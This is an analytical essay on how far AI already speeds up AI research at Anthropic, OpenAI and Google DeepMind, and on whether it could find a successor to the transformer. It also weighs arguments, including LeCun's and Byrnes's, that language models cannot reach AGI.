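Trammell's proposed test gives AI agents a problem chosen by someone else, and most automated AI research has so far worked the same way. AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic, and the best outside estimate is that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as a year ago, mainly because of AI. The results companies have made public are faster programs, well-run experiments and new variants of known designs. None is a change of method on the scale of the transformer, although companies keep their most valuable discoveries secret.

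### Faster engineering

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as savings in real training. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and shows that Claude overtook skilled people within a year.

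Claude also wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. Claude diagnoses faults as well as writing code. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days.

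In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at AL4, and that such work made up 26 per cent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. None of the work reached AL5, where AI would have to identify the problem itself, so the index can rise a long way while people still supply the ideas.

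OpenAI made a similar claim in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. They had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, which suggests that the system needs close supervision even on tasks that last hours rather than days.

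All these figures are self-reported. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's June numbers, which appeared days after the company filed to go public. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### How much faster research has become

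In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that on one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would mean the company would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower than the poll's.

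METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had also criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk (METR, 2026).

METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which people used mainly as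 a research assistant.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

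Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI. One way to reconcile this with a doubling of the pace is Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does a share $p$ of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest alone. If 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7, and

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/12} = 1.7, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 0.45$$

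On these numbers, doing that 45 per cent of the work instantly would raise the pace only to about 1.8. Any large further gain would have to come from AI helping with the other 55 per cent. This estimate is rough, because employees probably overestimate their productivity and the newest internal models finished training too late to have affected the index much. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding, which is the one most relevant to proposition 2.

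As thezvi observes, one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. A new method might produce a single jump, while many small improvements would be more likely to produce a faster pace. The unreleased models are evidence for the faster pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

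ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show others how to go faster. He also reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is the closest thing to an informed answer on whether Anthropic's systems have found a new paradigm, and it suggests they have not.

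Companies can understate their progress even when they have a commercial interest in overstating it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

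A doubled pace on well-specified tasks is still weak evidence about the search for a new learning principle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that existing data come mainly from tests of what AI systems can do, which may not reflect how far companies have automated real research. It proposes also tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

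### Search within a known design space

Automated search can find improvements that people have missed for decades, if people specify how to score the results. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts with a working program and an automatic scorer, both supplied by people. Gemini models propose changes to the program, the scorer runs each version, and the system keeps good versions as starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

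AlphaEvolve also improved the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It made one frequently used piece of code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. If $s$ is the share of training time that this code took, then

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad \text{so } s \approx 0.05$$

An infinitely fast version would therefore have saved only about 5 per cent. This is a real case of AI speeding up its own development, and at Gemini's scale even 1 per cent is worth a lot of money. But such gains soon run out unless AI can keep finding new parts of the system to improve.

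*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Yixiu Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented ASI-Arch, a system that searches for new model architectures. One language model proposes a change to an architecture and writes the code, the system trains a small network with it, and another language model analyses the result for the next round. The search began from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design with the same kind of self-correcting memory as the linear layers in Olmo Hybrid. The system ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 GPU-hours each, and the researchers counted 106 of the designs as new state-of-the-art linear-attention architectures.

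They also reported that the number of such discoveries grew in proportion to the compute used, and called this a scaling law for scientific discovery. The claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the count includes every design that passed a threshold, however narrowly, and could keep rising while the best design hardly improved. All 106 designs are variants of linear attention. The researchers also used a language model to trace where the ideas in the best designs came from. By their analysis, about half came from human papers, most of the rest came from studying earlier runs, and only about 7 per cent were original.

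The networks were also small. The search used networks of about 20 million weights, and the researchers retested the promising designs at about 340 million. Results also vary by chance from run to run. If all 1,773 designs had been only as good as the starting point, the luckiest would still have beaten it by more than three standard deviations of that random variation. Retesting removes much of this luck, but it cannot show whether the gains would hold at larger scale. When researchers retested transformer changes at larger scale in 2026, most brought no clear gain. ASI-Arch is therefore good evidence that AI can run the whole cycle of proposing and testing designs, but it gives little support to the idea that this cycle leads to a successor to the transformer.

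An Anthropic experiment of April 2026 gave AI agents more freedom. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that the method closed:

$$\frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak supervisor's result}}{\text{result with correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor's result}}$$

Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, sharing their findings, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which looks like the usual failure of small experiments, although the agents reached it much faster.

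### Judgement and new directions

When AI has to judge its own research without a fixed score, the results are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers for reasons other than programming. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have judged rival answers to their own questions harshly, but they also knew best what a good answer would involve.

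Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview, five months later.

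These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a share $f$ of a researcher's decisions are bad ones, the model's choice is better more than half the time only when

$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f) > 0.5, \qquad \text{so } f > 0.68$$

Presumably few researchers at Anthropic are wrong two-thirds of the time, so they should still make most of these decisions themselves. But the trend favours Claude, and a second opinion is worth having even if it helps mainly when the researcher has gone wrong. Most of the decisions concerned problems such as why a training run kept crashing, which are very different from deciding whether to abandon recurrent networks.

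Scientists also seem to use AI less for ideas than for other work. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports on an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions across all the sciences from August and September 2026.

| Kind of work | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
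| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The share of researchers' time that goes to ideas is more than three times the share of Claude Code sessions that does. This may be because AI is bad at ideas, or because people enjoy that part and keep it for themselves. A session about data analysis can also produce a good idea. The figures describe habits, which can change, but they match the pattern in the other evidence.

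Mathematics gives the best evidence that AI can be original, and the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős have become a common test. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems listed as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed. This was useful, and a similar search might have connected Gallager's method with Pearl's well before 1996, but it was not new mathematics. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle produced an original proof of problem 728 with little human help. By November, AI had contributed to far harder results, including the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

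This makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have written. But a mathematical problem comes with an exact statement, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Someone looking for a better learning method has neither advantage. When Werbos proposed backpropagation in the 1970s, nobody recognised it as an answer to a question they cared about.

### The chicken-and-egg argument

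The evidence so far suggests that AI helps most with routine research tasks and less with those that need real ingenuity. If this continues, if AGI needs a new learning principle, and if finding one takes a kind of ingenuity that AI lacks, then giving AI that ingenuity would require the new principle. Automation could speed up everything else fivefold, but people would still have to find the principle, working at about their old pace. In the earlier illustration of waiting times, $q$ would stay close to 1.

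This is a coherent possibility, and economic models that treat research as one quantity with one speed cannot rule it out. But it requires AI's ingenuity to stay low under ordinary improvement, which people who expect rapid progress deny. Anthropic argues that research taste may be just another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as it acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny. If so, AI systems could become good enough at research to find a paradigm shift without needing one first.

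Defenders of the argument reply that success at one task does not guarantee success at another. Search engines were an enormous advance and could find an excellent poem from a few typed words, but that was no reason to conclude that computers would soon write poetry. The logic is fair, but the analogy is less convincing when applied to systems that have improved at nearly every research task anyone has measured, including choosing the next step. Anthropic concedes that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that getting past this limit could require an architecture to replace the transformer, though it considers such a stall unlikely.

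Another reply is that inventing a paradigm is not a special kind of work. AlphaGo's makers combined, with great skill, convolutional networks, learning by self-play, and a method of searching through possible moves, all of which game-playing programs had used before. The result looked like a breakthrough only afterwards. The transformer's history partly supports this view, since most of its parts came from elsewhere and much of the work of fitting them together was trial and error. If paradigm shifts are ordinary research that happened to turn out well, then faster ordinary research should produce more of them. But someone still had to decide to drop recurrence, which thousands of other people's experiments had kept.

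Perhaps ingenuity is a kind of search that more computing can replace. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google had a program evolve learning methods out of basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, a method that three research groups had failed to find in the 1960s. However, the researchers had divided each candidate method into parts for setting up, predicting and learning, and had chosen simple tasks on which a partly correct method scored better than a wrong one. They also knew that the search space contained a method worth finding.

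A new paradigm may not offer such steady improvement. Sakana AI warns that the first attempt to move away from a strong method may perform worse, as neural networks did for decades before they overtook the alternatives. A system that keeps only what improves its score would discard such an idea at once. Sakana AI allows that the next breakthrough may come from AI improving itself, but wants people to keep looking elsewhere too. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since its own research group is looking elsewhere.

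Suppose that AI proposes 10,000 alternatives to the transformer and that one of them is good enough to replace it. Testing each at the size of the 2017 base model would take 12 hours on the machine the transformer's inventors used, or nearly 14 years in all. A thousand such machines would finish in five days. The AI's lack of ingenuity would then matter little, as long as a small test could identify the winner. If the winner showed its advantage only in runs a thousand times as large, the same thousand machines would need almost 14 years, and limited compute would delay the discovery. Proposition 2 would be false in both cases.

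Automated engineering may also help with neglected ideas. The early transformer only matched the LSTM until Shazeer rewrote the code, and most odd ideas never get an engineer that good. If AI could implement every one of them excellently within a day, people would only have to judge the results, and fewer good ideas would be rejected because of bad code. An Anthropic employee described work there as people having the ideas and models testing them about ten times as fast. Anthropic says its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. Automated engineering breaks the circle without requiring ingenuity from AI, although people must still have the right idea and recognise it.

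### What would count as a shift found by AI

A convincing case that AI had produced a paradigm shift would have to show both that the new method was a large advance and that the idea came from AI. To count as a large advance, the method should have a steeper scaling curve than the best existing one when researchers tune both with equal care. An ability that older methods lack at every tested size, such as retaining what it learns during use, would be stronger evidence. Outside groups would have to replicate the result, and most developers would eventually have to abandon the old method for their main problems. The 106 designs from ASI-Arch have not passed these tests.

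Whether an idea came from the AI or a researcher is harder to establish. If a researcher asks for an architecture without attention and AI supplies one, the researcher took the most important step. The idea would clearly be the AI's if people asked only for a better model and the system abandoned the existing design on its own, persisted after poor early results, and explained in advance why the new method should work. To show this, the developer would need to publish the instructions and the failed attempts along with the success.

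Researchers could run a cheaper test by training a capable model only on text written before Bahdanau's 2014 paper, giving it the translation systems of that time and a modest amount of compute, and seeing whether it arrives at attention and then at a network without recurrence. The transformer paper's experiments took little compute, so the search may not need much either. It would be hard to keep later knowledge out of the training text, and to train a model well enough on the smaller amount of text that remains. Success would not prove that AI could find the next paradigm, but repeated failure by models that excel at engineering would be far stronger evidence for the chicken-and-egg argument than any now available.

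AI systems could also discover a new paradigm without outsiders knowing. METR's reviewers saw internal results that the public may not see for months, and even their access was restricted. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress, but his reasons for hiding what drives the speed-up would apply even more strongly to a successor to the transformer.

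## Arguments that language models cannot be enough

Proposition 1 is that ordinary improvement cannot take language models to AGI. If it can, it matters much less who or what could invent a successor to the transformer. Defenders of the proposition rely on very different arguments, from a one-line calculation about errors to the existence of the human brain. The calculation fits current models badly, and the best-proved limits on transformers do not apply to models that write out their reasoning. The arguments about learning are harder to answer. Language models need far more data than people do, and they keep nothing from one task to the next unless someone retrains them or saves notes for them.

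### Errors that compound

In a lecture at Harvard University, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, declared that models which write one token after another are "doomed". His argument runs as follows:

1. Every token has some chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. These errors are independent of one another, and no later token can repair one.
3. An answer of $n$ tokens is therefore correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer.

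The numbers look terrible for any model that writes at length:

| Chance of an error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The formula also depends on the second premise, independence, which the slide did not state. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview that same month (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called independence "a very strong assumption".

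The argument that a language model's risk of error compounds with every token is too strong. Many tokens only finish a word or follow from grammar, so the risk is concentrated in a few real decisions. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 20 such decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, it comes out right 82 per cent of the time. If every token carried that risk, the figure would be 0.004 per cent.

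Errors can also be repairable. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests treating the model as either on track or off track, with some chance $r$ of getting back at each step. The probability of being on track after $n$ steps is then

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With $e$ at 1 per cent and $r$ at 10 per cent, this levels off at 91 per cent as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems at different answer lengths, but gives no results yet.

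A reliable checker helps even more. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Without any checking, it completes the proof about once in 200 attempts. If a program rejects every wrong step and the model gets three tries at each, the chance rises to

$$(1-0.1^3)^{50} \approx 95\%$$

This works for mathematics and much of programming, but few other kinds of work come with a perfect checker.

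Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue without LeCun's formula that scaling laws make it intractable to raise language models to scientific standards of reliability. Scaling alone is certainly an expensive way to remove errors, but developers have other methods, such as the checker described above.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a ceiling on reliability from how much of the right answer the available context determines. More context can raise the ceiling, except where the task is ambiguous. The result is a good reason not to expect perfection from language models, but a human worker given the same vague instructions would face a ceiling too.

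LeCun's calculation therefore gives little support to proposition 1. Under his assumptions, a model could make only one error in about 14,000 tokens if it were to get a 10,000-token answer right half the time. Reasoning models regularly write answers of that length, and developers got them to correct their own mistakes by adding a stage of training, without the redesign he thought necessary.

### A model of the world

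LeCun also argues that a system that learns only from text will lack common sense, however much text it is given. His reason is that people don't write down what everybody already knows, such as how a cup behaves when someone knocks it off a table, and common sense about complicated matters rests on this unwritten knowledge.

To show how much is missing, he estimated what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes per second:

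$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \times 10 \approx 1.15\times10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

A language model of the time learned from about $10^{13}$ tokens, or $2\times10^{13}$ bytes, so the child in LeCun's comparison had seen over 50 times as much data. The comparison is dated, since a training set of $10^{14}$ tokens would reduce the ratio to about six. LeCun also counts every byte from the eye as new information, although a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People blind from birth have common sense without any of this data. LeCun could answer that they learn through touch, which he thinks carries about as much information as sight.

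Fridman objected in the interview that jokes about broken mugs contain a lot of physics, and that a model with enough text could infer the rest. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn is not in any text. Developers have since trained leading models on images and video too, which makes LeCun's point less important.

But LeCun also objects to the usual way of learning from video, which is to predict the missing pixels. Much of what happens in a video is unpredictable and unimportant. In a video of a drive through a wood, for example, the model has to predict how every leaf will move. LeCun says that he and his colleagues tried pixel prediction for ten years and never got good representations from it.

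His alternative is joint-embedding prediction. One network turns what has happened so far, $x$, into a summary $s_x$, and another turns what happens next, $y$, into a summary $s_y$. Training reduces the error

$$D\left(s_y,\ \text{Pred}(s_x, a, z)\right)$$

where $a$ is an action, $z$ stands for whatever nobody could know in advance, and $D$ measures how far the prediction is from the real summary. The leaves can drop out of $s_y$, so the network does not have to predict them.

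The method fails if both networks give every scene the same summary, because the prediction is then always perfect but useless. LeCun's group prevents this with penalties that force summaries to differ between scenes and stop the entries within a summary from duplicating one another. To act, the system predicts where several sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one that scores best on its objective. In LeCun's example, a traveller plans a trip to Paris in increasing detail, from getting to the airport, to finding a taxi, to making single movements.

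The evidence for this approach is encouraging but modest. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This approach is a new learning principle on the ladder of changes, although it still uses transformers.

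Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, gave a good reply to LeCun in a debate reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He said that evolution also follows a very simple rule, yet it produced complex abilities. He argued that language models similarly develop internal circuits for mathematics that nobody programmed, and that they solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

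LeCun's predictions about intellectual work have not held up well. In his lecture, he said language models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. He told Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would look extremely different from language models. The first reasoning models appeared later that year, and they still generated text one token at a time.

His argument is more convincing for physical work, where robots remain far behind people. Whether that matters depends on whether the definition of AGI includes physical work, since a system could do nearly all intellectual work and still be very bad at clearing a dinner table.

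### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

LeCun also complained that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory are needed to solve a problem, makes this complaint precise.

Tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of $n$ swaps takes about $n$ steps if you follow the swaps in order. A transformer with 80 layers has only 80 steps in sequence, however long the list, because each layer processes all positions at once. It can save some steps by combining swaps in parallel, but theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

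Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far this limit recedes if the transformer may write intermediate tokens before it answers:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | Rough number for $n = 1{,}000$ | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot follow every such list of swaps, or always tell whether one-way streets connect two places |
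| In proportion to $\log n$ | 10 | Perhaps slightly more, but still not the street problem |
| In proportion to $n$ | 1,000 | Can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| In proportion to $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Can solve the street problem |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Varies | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Most problems that people consider practical for a computer can be solved in polynomial time.

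Writing helps because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. In the cup game, the model can write the ball's position after each swap. A small transformer can then work out the next position from the last one and the next swap. Over 1,000 tokens, information in an 80-layer model can pass through up to 80,000 layers in sequence.

The limits in the table assume that certain classes of problem are distinct, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results use an idealised kind of attention and a slightly altered form of normalisation. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a million passes through a large model would often take too much computation to be practical.

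Adding layers can also help. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the same two researchers showed that a transformer can handle both the cups and the streets without writing anything down if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the list of swaps then requires only a few more layers. A fixed-depth model can therefore solve some problems of ordinary size, though it must fail on sufficiently long ones.

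The formal limits affect what models can compute without writing out their steps. But they no longer support proposition 1, because reasoning models already write out their steps, which counts on the ladder as only an added part. Working in many steps makes reliability more important. A model that tracks 1,000 swaps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each finishes with no mistakes only 37 per cent of the time. Long chains of reasoning therefore depend on catching and repairing errors.

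### The cost in data

Patel makes a stronger argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay. One definition of intelligence is sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour has taken in about 200 million by adulthood. The leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, 50,000 to about a million times as much.

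The gap remains after pretraining. Developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for a task as small as producing a polished Word document. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook exercise once or twice. Patel concludes that models have improved mainly because developers trained them on a wider range of data, and that it is unclear whether the models have become much better at learning. The results of the experiment on public training recipes also suggest this.

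Could larger models close the gap? Larger models do learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has weights. But Hoffmann's scaling law puts a limit on the gain. Under the best division of compute, its term for limited size is about 0.82 times its term for limited data ($0.28/0.34$). An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so it could let the data term grow by a factor of 1.82 and still have the same loss. Since the data term falls as $D^{-0.28}$, the saving in data is

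$$\frac{D}{D_{\text{new}}} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. The calculation extrapolates a fitted formula to infinity, but a factor of ten is so far below 50,000 that a moderate error would not matter.

Patel argues that the human genome is too small to store a trained network, against the usual reply that evolution did the pretraining and so a baby doesn't start from nothing. The genome has three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution may still have found a good learning rule and good goals.

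He is right about the weights, but useful assumptions can be very compact. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognizable. The rules stayed the same, but the time people needed rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. Much of people's apparent speed at learning therefore comes from knowledge they already have. Some of that knowledge evolved and some was learned in childhood, and a fair comparison should count both as preparation.

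This reply works less well for later skills. A trained programmer can learn a new language without a hundred teachers, while a pretrained model still needs a huge number of examples. Sensory input doesn't fully explain the gap either. Patel estimates that everything a person sees and hears amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and models still need at least a hundred times as much. Deaf or blind people also take in far less and are just as intelligent.

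Another possibility is that people learn quickly because they choose what to learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, accepts that this could in theory explain the whole gap, but finds children's choices of what to explore not very impressive. It suggests instead that the brain is an extremely large network that makes very large adjustments as it learns, which would give poor results for a long time and then unusually general ones. If that guess is right, human-like learning requires a different way of training familiar networks, which is a much smaller change than a new learning principle.

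Patel raises the best practical objection to his own argument, which is that a company has to teach a model only once and can then run as many copies as it likes. If teaching an AI to do accounts costs 100,000 times as much as teaching one accountant, the investment is still worthwhile once the copies do the work of more than 100,000 accountants. *A Stargate for Data* forecasts that AI laboratories will be spending more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Companies can therefore automate common tasks even if models learn inefficiently. The difficulty is with rare tasks, new situations and jobs that keep changing, because nobody can collect the examples in advance.

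Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers do not need to collect more data. AI systems would first become excellent at AI research, then design a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person. The learning algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. A better algorithm discovered inside a data centre should therefore also work on tasks outside it.

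The same weakness then reappears in AI research. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If they invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, so they might be worse at working with it than with the transformer. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI could write a lot of training material about the new method, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from such material than from human writing. A company might also avoid promising methods because the AI models doing its research handle them badly.

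Forethought expects the tax to slow progress without stopping it. That seems reasonable if AI has already matched human researchers. But the tax also gives defenders of proposition 2 a mechanism they had lacked. AI could be very good at refining transformers and much worse at replacing them, simply because of its training data.

### Learning that lasts

A new employee is often of little use for the first few months but valuable after a year, because she has learned how the office works. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so it is no better on its hundredth day than on its first. If most jobs require this kind of learning, language models will not do them as well as people do. This argument from continual learning is the basis for Sutskever's preference for a quick learner over a finished product.

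Developers can work around the problem by putting the relevant history in the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. Models learn surprisingly well from examples in their context, and older research helps explain why. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) studied LSTMs that, after extensive training on many related tasks, could learn a new task of the same kind from very little data. Slow, wasteful training can therefore produce a fast learner, though these networks learned fast only within a narrow domain.

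Context is also limited in size. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day, that is

$$\frac{750{,}000}{2{,}000 \times 16} \approx 23 \text{ days}$$

A model can summarise older material or look it up when needed, which works well for facts such as a client's preferences but less well for skills. In a 2025 essay, Patel compared teaching a model skills this way to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which would not produce a good player however many notes there were.

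The other substitute is periodic retraining. A company could gather what millions of copies experienced and train the next model on it, which no human worker can match. But the next model may arrive months later, clients may refuse to share their data, and training on new material tends to damage old skills unless developers mix in enough of the old material. The experience of one small office would also be a tiny part of the training set, and current methods would learn little from it. Forethought raises the same problem for new research methods, and notes that it would disappear if training were about as sample-efficient as human learning.

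Continual learning is largely the same problem as sample efficiency. If a model could learn reliably from a handful of examples, a company could retrain it every night, and it would matter little that the model did not learn during the day. It is still unclear how fundamental a change the solution requires. Better notes, larger contexts, or a version of the self-correcting memories in Titans that did not reset would add parts to existing models. Changing the main weights safely after a few examples would probably take a new learning principle.

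### Byrnes and the human cortex

Byrnes offers the fullest defence of the claim that AGI waits on a discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain:

1. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times, that starts with random connections.
2. Without any change to their brains, people went on to invent farming, science and computers.
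3. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because it has to fit into a small genome.
4. Nobody knows how it works, and language models do not use it.
5. A different and far more powerful learning algorithm is therefore waiting for someone to discover it.

He also believes that language models will never reach this level, but he doesn't argue for this there. He expects that training a human-level system from scratch will take less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about $2\times10^{22}$ operations. Ten H100 chips at full speed could do that in 23 days. The discovery would come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their code, not from the owners of the largest data centres.

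If he is right, all three propositions are true. The timing of AGI would depend on when someone finds the missing idea, and neither larger data centres nor automated programmers would speed that up much. But his estimate of 5 to 25 years isn't especially long. He also thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, getting it to surpass people at everything may take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of work.

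The argument shows convincingly that a more efficient learner is possible, but not that a less efficient one must fail. Birds were evidence that flight was possible, but engineers built aeroplanes without copying the way birds flap their wings. Byrnes therefore needs his separate claim about the limits of language models, which he does not defend.

Byrnes considers why nobody has found the algorithm, given the money at stake. He concedes that large breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. That example may now count against him. He expected language models to remain research tools in the same category as search engines, but if the proof claimed in 2026 is correct, a language model helped to find it.

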